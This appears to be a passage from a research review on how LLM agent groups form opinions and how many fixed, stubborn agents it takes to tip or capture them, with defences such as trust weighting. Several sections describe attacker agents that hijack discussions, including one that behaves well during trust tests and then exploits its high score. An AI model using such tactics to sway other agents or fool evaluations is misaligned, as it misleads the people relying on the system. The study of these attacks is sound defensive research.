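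Thresholds below 10% appear instead near the edges of the region, in two kinds of groups. The first has a weak majority force. Fewer than one fixed agent per ten regular ones can move a group away from its preferred opinion only if β is below about 1.5. The second is stuck on the opinion its model leans against. A few fixed agents can tip it back to the preferred opinion, but that is hardly an attack in the paper's sense. In a group of 50, chance could lower the measured threshold somewhat further.

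This theory therefore does not predict the most alarming case, in which a tiny minority permanently turns a strongly conforming group against its own bias.

### Larger groups and a weaker majority force

So far, β has been a constant. An earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), found that β often falls as the group grows. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as "AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale", according to *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026).

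That study tested ten models and had agents choose between two meaningless letters, *k* and *z*. The program randomly swapped the letters' roles to cancel any preference for either letter, so the bias *h* drops out of the equation. In groups of 50 that started evenly split, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

Unanimity requires more than β above 1. In a unanimous group, an agent picks the other letter with a probability of about e<sup>−2β</sup>. A group of *N* agents then has about *N*e<sup>−2β</sup> dissenters at any time, and this is less than one only if

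$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

The requirement rises with group size, from about 2 for 50 agents to 3.5 for 1,000, while β falls, so the two curves cross at a critical group size. The time to reach unanimity grows exponentially beyond that size. De Marzo and colleagues put the critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the requirement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the same figures for the published version.

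A group beyond its critical size can still have a large and lasting majority. At 30 agents, Llama's β is about 1.7, which keeps around 96% of a group on one side. Fixed agents can therefore capture such a group, apart from the few agents that hold the other opinion at any given moment.

Fixed agents may even need a smaller share of a larger group to overturn its majority. If β is 3 in a group of 50 regular agents and 1.5 in a group of 500, with no bias in either, the critical density falls from 24.3% to 8.9%. The number of fixed agents needed rises only from about 16 to about 49, although there are ten times as many regular agents. If β falls below 1, there is no stable majority, and fixed agents can only shift the average.

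The newer study found no such decline. When De Marzo and colleagues varied the group size from 20 to 500 with Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. A smaller bias also lowers the threshold for moving a group away from its preferred opinion. With β = 2, the threshold would fall from 22.1% towards 15.9%. The study used three opinion pairs, all with meaningful labels, so either the labels or the newer models could explain the difference from the earlier study.

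### Counting the list and following it

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) proposes that the decline occurs because models have difficulty reading long lists. Itkin gave six models the original prompt with lists of different lengths. Every model recognised a 75/25 majority at any length. Slim majorities were harder, and GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B responded to them more weakly as the list grew. The response of DeepSeek's chat model stayed constant, at β ≈ 1.9. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slim majorities perfectly.

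Itkin then added the totals to GPT-4o's prompt, so that it no longer had to count, and the decline disappeared. This is good evidence that something about extracting the count from the list causes the decline.

But GPT-4o can apparently identify the majority when asked. In a control test, Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common, and its accuracy did not fall as the list got longer. Itkin takes this as support for the perception account because it rules out a general problem with long prompts. The result also counts against the simplest form of that account, since a model that couldn't read the list would have failed this test too. The 2024 study had likewise found little difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, and had linked the decline to the social side of the prompt. One explanation for these results is that GPT-4o can count a long list but often doesn't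 when the prompt asks for its opinion.

The critical group sizes in the two papers are hard to compare. Itkin's criterion for a critical size is that β falls to 1, where a lasting majority disappears. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia use the stricter condition for unanimity. DeepSeek's constant β of 1.9 gives no critical size by the first criterion and one of about 45 agents by the second. This explains some of the gap between Itkin's estimate of about 900 for GPT-4o and the original 80. (Itkin also used a newer Llama model, and cites the original Llama figure as 50 where the 2024 paper has 30.)

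The critical density of fixed agents depends on how β changes with group size. If β stays at 1.9 and there is no bias, the critical density is about 15% in a group of any size. For a model that counts perfectly and always joins the majority, it is near 50%, also at any size. If list reading is the main cause of the decline in β, a designer could raise the critical density of a large group just by adding the totals to each agent's prompt.

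### A percentage needs a group size

Giving agents the totals does not always remove the effect of group size. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents running on a small Mistral model how many of the accounts they followed had shared a post, rather than giving them a list to count, and asked whether they would share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, which is the same fraction, an agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

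An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to follow once 28% to 34% of them had shared. With 152 contacts, the threshold was 8% to 12%. Applying the 20-contact threshold to an agent with 152 contacts would overestimate the required percentage about threefold.

The task differs from choosing between two opinions because the prompt told agents to maximise engagement, and agents could not unshare a post. Group size mattered less in conformity tests that used other tasks. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that going from five other participants to ten often made little difference, and that in many cases models conformed more with five than with ten.

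A critical density therefore carries over from a small group to a large one only if β and *h* stay the same. The number of fixed agents needed then grows in proportion to the size of the group. If β or *h* changes, a density of 22% measured with 50 agents could be too high or too low for 5,000. One can check this with a single agent by showing it lists of 5,000 entries with different majorities, fitting β and *h* to its answers, and recalculating the threshold.

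## When the response is gradual and no tipping point exists

Agents that must pick one of two opinions can switch abruptly when the majority changes, but agents can also hold opinions by degree. An agent that is 90% sure of something may drop to 80% after hearing several doubters. If regular agents respond in proportion to what they hear, fixed agents still influence them, but there is no density of fixed agents at which the group's opinion suddenly shifts.

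### Averaging, with and without an anchor

The simplest proportional rule is DeGroot averaging, which Morris DeGroot described in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number, and in every round the agent replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions it hears and, usually, its own. A connected group without fixed agents normally ends up agreeing on one number.

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an anchor, which pulls each agent back towards its first opinion:

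$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0)$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to one for each agent. *Opinion Dynamics: A Comprehensive Overview* (2025) calls λ the susceptibility, but I will call it openness. A fixed agent has λ = 0 and never moves. An agent with λ = 1 has no anchor, and DeGroot averaging is the case in which every agent has λ = 1.

*Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) proves that a group with stubborn agents settles into a single steady state. Each agent's final opinion is a weighted average of the initial opinions of agents that are at least partly stubborn, so the initial opinions of fully open agents have no lasting effect. If all the stubborn agents start with the same opinion, everyone ends up with it.

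Under both rules, no opinion can leave the range of the first opinions, as *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out. (LLM agents do sometimes leave the range of opinions they hear, which is one reason why *Network Topology Does Not Matter* rejects averaging models for them.)

Now suppose that a share *p* of the group is fixed at 1, while every regular agent starts at 0 and has the same openness λ. If the regular agents currently stand at *x* and everyone hears everyone equally, the average opinion they hear is $p + (1-p)x$. Their next opinion is

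$$x_{\text{next}} = \lambda\,[\,p + (1-p)\,x\,]$$

and setting $x_{\text{next}} = x$ gives

$$x = \frac{\lambda p}{1-\lambda(1-p)}$$

| Density *p* | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1 |

The denominator equals $(1-\lambda) + \lambda p$, so the outcome depends on how the fixed agents' pull, $\lambda p$, compares with the anchor's pull, $1-\lambda$. The regular agents end up halfway when the two are equal, which takes 25% fixed agents at $\lambda = 0.8$ but only about 5% at $\lambda = 0.95$. Without an anchor, any share of fixed agents wins completely, as it does when agents copy a random peer.

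A short experiment may not reveal whether there is an anchor. With 10% fixed agents, regular agents with λ = 1 reach 0.65 after ten rounds, and those with λ = 0.95 reach 0.52. The first group eventually approaches 1, while the second levels off near 0.66.

### The slope test

In the formula above, $x_{\text{next}}$ is a straight line in *x* with slope λ(1 − *p*), which is below one whenever there are any fixed agents. A line flatter than the diagonal $x_{\text{next}} = x$ crosses it exactly once, so there is one steady state at every density, and it moves smoothly as *p* changes.

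The first fixed agents have the largest effect. At λ = 0.95, the first 1% moves the regular agents by 0.16, while increasing the fixed share from 20% to 40% moves them by only another 0.09. In a group with a tipping point, the first few fixed agents usually have very little effect.

The same reasoning applies to curved responses. Let the group response *F*(*x*) be the average opinion that regular agents adopt next when their current average is *x*. To have two stable states with a tipping point between them, the curve must cross the diagonal three times, which it can do only if its slope exceeds one somewhere. If the slope is below one everywhere, the group has a single steady state and can't tip.

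A slope above one makes tipping possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the theory of De Marzo and colleagues, when there are no fixed agents, the curve's steepest slope equals the majority force β. With β = 2 and a bias of 0.5, the curve is steep in the middle, but the bias raises it so much that it crosses the diagonal only once.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured slopes of this kind by showing an agent a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varying that opinion, and recording how far the agent's own answer moved. The slope ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a control test on two models, a number without a speaker had about the same effect as a neighbour's opinion.

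When five neighbours gave the same opinion, the slope rose to 0.42 for Claude and 0.67 for GPT-5.5. In written discussions among six agents, however, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents converged even though these models had the lowest one-neighbour slopes, while DeepSeek agents stayed divided. A separate measure of how far an agent moves towards a group's written opinions did predict which groups converged. The slope therefore has to be measured in the setting where the group will operate.

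A measured slope below one doesn't by itself prove that an agent has an anchor, because Yang varied the neighbours' opinions while holding the agent's own opinion constant. If an agent gives 0.42 of the weight to its neighbours and 0.58 to its own current opinion, the total slope is one, and the fixed agents eventually win it over completely. A straight line fitted to the whole range can also hide a short, steep stretch, which is where a tipping point would be.

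### One stubborn agent in a discussion

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested the anchored model on six language models. Groups of four to eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions about common sense and about choosing software tools. In each of ten rounds, agents read their neighbours' messages and stated how likely they thought each answer was. One agent had instructions to keep defending a randomly chosen wrong answer and to rebut the others.

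Abedini and colleagues fitted the equations to the agents' stated probabilities afterwards; the agents themselves did not calculate averages. The equations explained 85% to 98% of the variance, depending on the language model and the type of question. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, they still explained 77% to 97% of the variance in rounds eight to ten. Those rounds are fairly easy to predict, though, because opinions in these discussions usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also do well.

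Their version of the model includes the agent's current opinion. The first opinion has weight γ, and a share α of the remaining weight goes to the current opinion. The steady state is then the same as for an agent with openness

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

Without an anchor, slow updating only delays capture. With an anchor, it also leaves an agent closer to its first opinion, because the anchor acts on the agent in every round. With γ = 0.1, for example, openness is 0.9 for an agent that gives no weight to its current opinion and 0.64 for one that gives it a weight of α = 0.8.

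In theory, one stubborn agent fully converts a connected group of agents without anchors, but only shifts agents with anchors. The experiments used a related measure, the share of regular agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions the whole group got right without a stubborn agent. This share averaged 33% in fully connected groups of six. It was about twice as high when the stubborn agent was at the centre of a star-shaped network.

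Abedini and colleagues call the group hijacked when the stubborn agent's first opinion has more than half the weight in the final average. In a fully connected group where everyone gets equal attention, this happens when openness exceeds 0.77 for a group of six, or 0.84 for a group of eight. The stubborn agent's influence rises smoothly through the halfway mark, so opinions don't change abruptly at these values.

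Counting answers can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose identical agents gradually lower their belief in the right answer from 60% to 40% as the density of fixed agents increases. They all switch their stated answer at the same density, when they begin to consider the wrong answer more likely, and they would switch back if the density fell again.

### Is the first opinion really the anchor?

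*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz et al., 2026) found almost no anchoring to first opinions in simulated discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control. The simulations used 30 agents and three families of open models. The weight on an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04, although the prompts kept reminding agents of it. A model with this anchoring predicted the discussions no better than plain averaging. Adding a pull towards an opinion that depended on the LLM and the topic improved predictions much more.

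The two studies may be compatible. In the multiple-choice discussions, each agent's first opinion was the language model's own answer, so attachment to the first opinion looks the same as a bias towards the answer the model tends to give. Probine and colleagues assigned the first opinions, which separates the two effects.

The slope test works whether regular agents are anchored to their first opinions or pulled towards the model's preference. Either constant pull moves the line up or down without making it steeper, so there is still no tipping point. But when the fixed agents leave, anchored agents return to their first opinions, while agents pulled towards the model's preference all drift towards the same opinion.

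### Three ways to weaken a stubborn agent

Abedini and colleagues derive their defences from the anchored model. The first is to add regular agents, which reduces the attention the stubborn agent gets. At an openness of 0.8, the formula gives regular agents an opinion of 0.57 in a group of four and 0.36 in a group of eight, where 1 is full agreement with the stubborn agent. Larger groups were also generally harder to mislead in the experiments.

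Another defence is to make regular agents less open, for example by telling them to examine peers' claims critically. This usually helped, though only slightly with Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model. But it also makes the group less able to agree when one member has a good argument. The most consistent improvement came from prompts that made regular agents more persuasive.

The last defence is to lower the weight that regular agents give the stubborn agent. In a group of six with an openness of 0.8, regular agents that weight their five peers equally, at 0.2 each, settle at 0.44. If they cut the stubborn agent's weight to 0.05, they settle at 0.17.

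The system's owner set these weights by testing each agent on ten questions with known answers and putting the resulting trust scores in the other agents' prompts. Against an attacker that answered wrongly from the start, this cut the attack success rate from 22% to 3% with Qwen3 and from 19% to 2% with GPT-5 mini.

When an attacker behaved well during the test, its success rate rose to 61% with Qwen3 and 83% with GPT-5 mini, far above the rates without any defence. Continued checks on a random fifth of the later questions reduced these rates to 8% and 35%. Agents had instructions to follow the consensus of trusted peers, so a high score could make an attacker very hard to ignore.

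### A belief layer that cannot tip

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) updated agents' opinions with a fixed formula instead of letting the language model decide how to change them. A separate program stores each agent's opinion as a number. When the agent speaks, a language model turns the number into a short comment on whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. A second call to the model estimates how strongly the comment supports the railway. The program then uses the formula to move each listener's opinion towards that estimate.

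The formula treats every comment as one unit of evidence, and an agent's stubbornness, κ, is the amount of evidence behind its first opinion. With each new comment, evidence from earlier comments loses 30% of its weight, while the evidence behind the first opinion never fades. In the long run, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model with an openness of

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+0.3\,\kappa}$$

Akbar and colleagues ran groups of 20 agents on four models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As they increased the share of fixed agents from 5% to 40%, the average opinion of the regular agents rose smoothly with every model. The regular agents had κ = 4, which means an openness of about 0.45. At that openness, the averaging formula predicts that they move 4% of the way towards the fixed agents when 5% of the group is fixed, and 25% of the way when 40% is fixed.

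The update rule guaranteed this smooth rise. Akbar and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can't produce a tipping point, because each step moves an agent's opinion in proportion to the difference between the opinions it hears and its own. The experiment therefore can't show that unmodified language models lack tipping points. Those models have no update rule imposed on them, and in Ashery's and De Marzo's experiments their opinions sometimes changed sharply.

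It does show that putting opinions into words and back again need not create a tipping point. The estimates listeners received correlated with speakers' beliefs at 0.94 to 0.97. But the proof assumes that listeners hear those beliefs accurately, and the two GPT models made moderate opinions sound more extreme, which steepens the group response. At an openness of 0.45, the exaggeration would have to more than double small differences of opinion to create a tipping point, but with very open agents a slight exaggeration could be enough.

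Small errors in one direction can also add up. When agents had almost no stubbornness and their opinions started at an average of 0.50, the groups agreed on 0.50 with GPT-5.4, but on 0.15 with Claude and 0.01 with Llama. Claude's and Llama's comments sounded more opposed to the railway than the speakers were, and the agents had little stubbornness to keep them near their starting opinions.

If old evidence never fades, the first opinion gradually loses all its weight. Any fixed minority then wins eventually, but very slowly, because each new comment carries less weight as earlier ones accumulate. With 10% fixed agents, the elapsed time must grow roughly a thousandfold to halve the remaining gap. In a short experiment, such slow change would look much like the effect of an anchor.

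### Forecasting an attack from ordinary behaviour

Magistrali and Shani let the language model make the decisions and measured how it responded. Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B met in pairs and chose between options A and B in an ambiguous case. The prompt rewarded them for matching their partner. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and influence could spread only through these memories.

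The first 15 rounds had no fixed agents. From these rounds, Magistrali and Shani calculated *g*(*d*), the average probability that an agent chose A when *d* of its five remembered partners had chosen A. They then predicted what would happen if some agents always chose A.

If regular agents choose A with probability *m*, a random partner does so with probability $\phi = p + (1-p)m$. Treating the five memories as independent gives the group response

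$$F(m) = \sum_{d=0}^{5} \binom{5}{d}\,\phi^d\,(1-\phi)^{5-d}\,g(d)$$

and the forecast is the value of *m* at which *F*(*m*) = *m*. The researchers recorded the forecasts for two, four and five fixed agents before running those tests. They later applied the same curve to larger groups.

| Group size | Fixed agents | Density *p* | Forecast for A | Observed for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 59.9% | 60.6% |
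| 12 | 4 | 33.3% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 12 | 5 | 41.7% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| 24 | 8 | 33.3% | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| 24 | 12 | 50% | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| 48 | 16 | 33.3% | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| 48 | 24 | 50% | 70.7% | 67.4% |

The percentages are average probabilities among regular agents. Without fixed agents, the average was about 53%, so even making half the group fixed added only around 15 percentage points. The effect was similar in groups of 24 and 48 with the same density of fixed agents, as the theory predicts.

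The first three forecasts were off by less than one percentage point. The official criterion was an error of at most five points, which a constant guess of 65% would also have met. In the larger groups, the forecasts were consistently about three points too high. Across group sizes, a straight line fitted to the same data had an average error of 1.0 points, compared with 2.3 for the measured curve. These agents therefore behaved much like the averaging agents above, with an openness of roughly a half.

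### How steep was the curve?

The slope of *F* can't exceed five times the largest step in *g*, because a change in φ affects each of the five memory slots. The largest step was about 0.18, so the slope is at most 0.904. Because this is below 1, the fitted curve has only one steady state, whatever the number of fixed agents.

The bound is uncertain, because when Magistrali and Shani resampled their runs, its 95% interval went from 0.783 to 1.021, which includes values above one. The largest step also had the least data, since agents rarely saw five A's in a row before the fixed agents arrived. But a bound above one wouldn't prove that the group could tip. The actual slopes at the steady states were far lower, falling from 0.47 without fixed agents to 0.31 with six, and the steepest slope in the range the group could occupy without fixed agents was about 0.61.

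Llama 3.1 8B moved towards the majority of its five memories but did not always adopt it. If it had always picked the option it remembered more often, the group response would have had a slope of 1.9 at an even split, which is steep enough to produce a tipping point.

The bound also depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.7 in the experiments. Recalculating the same probabilities for a temperature of 0.5 raises the bound to 1.03, and for 0.2 to 1.19. Nobody ran groups at these lower temperatures, so it is unknown whether the same agents would tip if their outputs were less random.

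The result covers only one small model. Magistrali and Shani also tried Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 models, but these gave nearly certain answers in almost every version of the task, so the models' response couldn't be measured in the same way. They may still respond to their peers, because a response curve that is flat almost everywhere may contain a steep jump.

### What stated reasons change

The forecasts so far counted only choices, but the same number of A's can have a different effect when agents also give reasons. Magistrali and Shani tested this with a version of the task in which an explicit rule required B. Regular agents chose A about 1% of the time, and six fixed agents who only repeated A made almost no difference. When the fixed agents added an argument, the rate rose to nearly 5%. The forecast did not predict this increase because it had no term for arguments.

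In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o agents adopted a peer's wrong answer in 64% of cases when they saw only the answer, 78% when it came with irrelevant reasoning, and 87% when it came with specific but wrong reasoning. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected agents and questions that were likely to flip. The comparison still suggests that a fixed agent gains influence by arguing, even if the argument is bad.

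Regular agents can give reasons too, which might protect them from the fixed agents' influence. In one of Magistrali and Shani's experiments, three fixed agents among twelve argued for A under the title of senior expert. When regular agents' reasons were hidden, support for A rose from 26% to 47%. When their reasons were visible, it went from 43% to 41%. The fixed agents had much less effect when reasons were visible, but those reasons had already made A more popular, so the final levels were only six points apart.

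A follow-up with six fixed agents separated these effects by running each group with and without an attack. It also included a control that replaced the regular agents' reasons with random words of the same length.

| Regular agents' reasons | A without fixed agents | A with six fixed agents | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 |
| Genuine | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 |
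| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 |

Genuine reasons made the group less responsive to fixed agents, but random words left it with the lowest support for A. If the aim is to keep support for A below a certain level, the starting level of support can matter more than the group's resistance to fixed agents.

Agents can be as accurate with mismatched reasons as with matching ones. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) reports that, on science questions, agents were right 88.0% of the time when they saw reasons with the matching answers and 88.7% when the researchers had shuffled the reasons. Shuffling also led to the fewest groups agreeing on a wrong answer. On a broader set of questions, writing the reasons before the answers made groups converge more often on correct answers, though it could also strengthen wrong ones.

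A response curve from agents that exchange only their choices may therefore have the wrong height and slope for agents that also explain them. None of these studies tested whether giving reasons can push the slope above one.

### Why some groups recover and others stay captured

If the group response without fixed agents has a slope below one everywhere, the group has only one stable level of support and returns to it once the fixed agents leave. Magistrali and Shani exposed groups of twelve to six fixed agents for either 5 or 30 rounds, then replaced the fixed agents with new regular ones. After another 30 rounds, support for A was 52.9% in one case and 53.1% in the other, close to the levels before exposure, so the longer exposure had no larger lasting effect.

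Fresh agents with empty memories make recovery easier, so the researchers also tried other ways of ending the attack. In some runs, the fixed agents became regular agents and kept their memories from the attack. In others, the fixed agents left and only the six regular agents remained. Average support returned to roughly its old level in both cases. Individual groups were less steady, and only one of the four six-agent groups ended within five points of its own starting level.

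Magistrali and Shani also count a group as captured when at least three quarters of its regular agents choose A in three successive rounds. By this definition, all four groups of six were captured again 48 to 56 rounds after the fixed agents had left. Small groups can meet this definition by chance. If six agents each choose A with probability 69%, at least five of them do so in about 40% of rounds. One of eight groups that never had fixed agents also met the definition.

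The response curve crossed the diagonal three times in De Marzo and colleagues' group that stayed captured, and the fixed agents pushed that group past the middle crossing. The curve for their group that returned to renewable energy crossed the diagonal only once.

A shift can last even without two stable states. When agents average opinions without an anchor, the slope is exactly one once the fixed agents are gone, so every consensus is a steady state and regular agents keep whatever average opinion they have reached. Longer exposure to the fixed agents leaves a larger permanent shift, with no threshold between success and failure.

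*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind. The researchers added 80 opposing AI agents to a simulated human population and later withdrew them. Withdrawing them at time step 10 left a lasting shift of 1%, and withdrawing them at step 30 left a lasting shift of 5.5%. This fits averaging without an anchor, but it could also come from a mixture of simulated people who tipped and others who did not.

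Recovery can also be too slow to notice. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the distance from the old opinion is multiplied by λ in each round after the fixed agents leave. At λ = 0.5, half of the shift is gone after one round, but at λ = 0.95, this takes 13 or 14 rounds. An experiment at λ = 0.95 that ends after five rounds would find most of the shift still there.

In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a prompt made one agent on a hiring panel biased for two rounds. The bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the researchers removed the prompt. Repeating the test with the prompt in place for different numbers of rounds would help explain why. If the panel has two stable states, the bias should fade when the prompt is used briefly and reach about the same final level whenever it is used for longer. If the agents average one another's opinions and nothing pulls them back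 to their original ones, the final bias should grow steadily with the number of rounds.

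## When the model's own preference outweighs the fixed agents

An LLM agent may change its answer even when nobody tries to persuade it. A model that has just reported 50% confidence in a claim may report 70% when the next message only asks it to reconsider, because of what it learned in training or because it tends to agree with statements. This change, called drift, plays the same role as the bias *h* in groups that follow the majority, and it acts on every regular agent in every round. To move the group toward a different answer, fixed agents must have a stronger influence than the drift.

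*Network Topology Does Not Matter*, by Sahil Dhayalkar, measures drift in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and tests how much fixed agents can counteract it.

### One exchange at a time

Dhayalkar wrote each agent's starting opinion into the chat as if the model had already stated it. The conversation opened with a claim, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and a question about how likely it was to be true. The model's supposed answer followed, for example 35%. The next message gave another participant's estimate, such as 80%, and requested an updated figure. Combining seven starting opinions, seven peer opinions, four wordings and 45 claims gives 8,820 measurements per model. Another 315 per model included no peer opinion, only a request to reconsider. The total for eight models is 73,080.

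Dhayalkar's program read the probability a model gave to every number from 00 to 99, instead of having it write an answer. The average of those numbers, weighted by probability, was the model's credence, or degree of belief in the claim. This method removes sampling randomness, but a model that splits its probability evenly between 20 and 80 gets a credence of about 0.5, even though it would almost never write 50.

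An update that ends outside the range between the agent's own opinion and the peer's is a hull escape, which averaging rules out.

| Model | Hull escapes | Hull escapes against the model's own drift | Moves away from the peer | Drift, true claims | Drift, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
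| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

Most hull escapes, in which an update lands outside the range between the agent's number and the peer's, come from the model's own drift. With Llama, 41% of updates leave this range, but only 4% leave it against the direction the model moves without a peer. The design also makes escapes easy, because in a seventh of the pairs the peer repeats the agent's own number, so the range is a single point and any change leaves it.

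Dhayalkar describes the moves away from the peer as active repulsion, but that column isn't corrected for drift. Suppose a Llama agent at 50% on the octopus claim sees a peer's answer of 20% and moves up to 70% because the model has learned that octopuses have three hearts. The update counts as repulsion even if the agent would have moved to 80% without the peer. Rounding may also add to the count. The program divides answers by 99, so a model that repeats its starting figure of 95% gets a credence of 0.96 and appears to have moved away from any peer with a lower credence.

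Yang tested five larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for repulsion by confronting an agent that held a strong opinion with a hostile neighbour. Every model either moved towards the neighbour or stayed put. Smaller models could behave differently, but showing repulsion in them would require comparing their answers after hearing the peer with their answers after no message.

The last two columns of the table compare drift on true and false claims. Llama drifts up on true claims and down on false ones, so its drift reflects factual knowledge. The two smallest Qwen models drift up by nearly the same amount on both, so their drift reflects a tendency to agree whether or not the claim is true.

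### Small shifts add up

If each exchange raises the average opinion by *b*, a group that starts at $m_0$ is at $m_0 + bt$ after *t* rounds, until it nears the top of the scale. If *b* is 0.1, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 in six rounds, and one that starts at 0.7 reaches it in two. The starting point affects only how long the group takes to get there. In Dhayalkar's simulations, groups running on the two smallest Qwen models ended in the same place whether they began at 0.3 or 0.7. With four of the other models, groups that started 0.1 apart were still 0.02 to 0.05 apart after 30 rounds.

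Drift also occurred in live groups of 12 agents that talked for eight rounds. On false claims, such as that humans use only 10% of their brains, Gemma 3 4B agents finished at an average credence of 0.79 and Qwen2.5 7B agents at 0.73, while Llama agents finished at 0.14.

The first two results don't fit the simple sum, because both models have a slightly negative drift on false claims in the table. The table averages over fifteen myths and all pairs of opinions, but the groups discussed only two of those myths and spent most of their time in one part of the scale. An average drift close to zero therefore doesn't reliably predict even which direction a group will move.

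### Ten per cent fixed at 95%

Dhayalkar tested fixed agents only in simulations. Running 10,000 live agents would have cost too much, so the simulations replaced each model with a fitted rule. Given an agent's opinion and a peer's, the rule looks up the measured response, interpolating between the seven grid points. In each of 30 rounds, every agent heard one random neighbour. The fixed agents, who made up between 0 and 10% of the population, kept a credence of 0.95 throughout. Combining four claims (one true, two false and one uncertain), three starting averages and 27 networks gave 324 runs per model for each share of fixed agents.

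Raising the fixed share from zero to 10% moved the final average by at most 0.15. Plain averaging would have moved it much further. If regular agents move halfway towards whoever they hear, and one peer in ten is fixed, the average gap to the fixed agents shrinks by 5% per round. After 30 rounds the gap would be $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$ of its original size, and a group that began at 0.5 would end near 0.85.

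The size of each effect in a single round helps explain the difference. With regular agents at 0.5, the fixed agents raise the average by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.45$, or about 0.02. Llama's drift on false claims lowers it by 0.09, four times as much. Mistral's drift is about as strong as Llama's, and Gemma 2's is nearly twice as strong as the fixed agents' pull. In these models, drift outweighs a fixed minority of 10% that defends a falsehood.

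The test reveals little about whether fixed agents would outweigh the preferences of the two smallest models, because all the fixed agents supported the claim under discussion and these models drift towards agreement anyway. Their groups end at 0.90 and 0.95 with neutrally worded messages, so the fixed agents can barely move them further. Dhayalkar calls the set-up the best possible case for fixed agents. Placing the fixed agents at 0.05, against the drift, would have been a harder and more informative test.

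The simulations also stop at 10% fixed agents, below most of the thresholds in earlier sections. A group that holds out against 10% could still give way at 20%. The fixed agents could state only a number, although in other experiments fixed agents were more effective when they gave arguments. The fitted rule was checked only against live groups of 12 with no fixed agents.

Wording had a larger effect than the fixed agents did. Dhayalkar reran identical groups with messages that were neutral, assertive, hedged or wordy. For seven of the eight models, the highest and lowest final average credences across these wordings differed by a mean of more than 0.15, and for Qwen2.5 3B the difference was 0.43. Confident wording often lowered the final credence. For example, Gemma 3 4B groups ended at 0.81 with neutral messages and at 0.48 when every speaker claimed to be certain.

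### Did the fixed agents fragment the group?

Dhayalkar concludes that fixed agents disperse and fragment a population instead of capturing it. He bases this on the consensus rate, the share of runs in which opinions end with a standard deviation below 0.12.

| Model | Final average, neutral wording | Consensus, no fixed agents | Consensus, 10% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 100% | 83.3% |
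| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.63 | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.45 | 90.7% | 16.7% |

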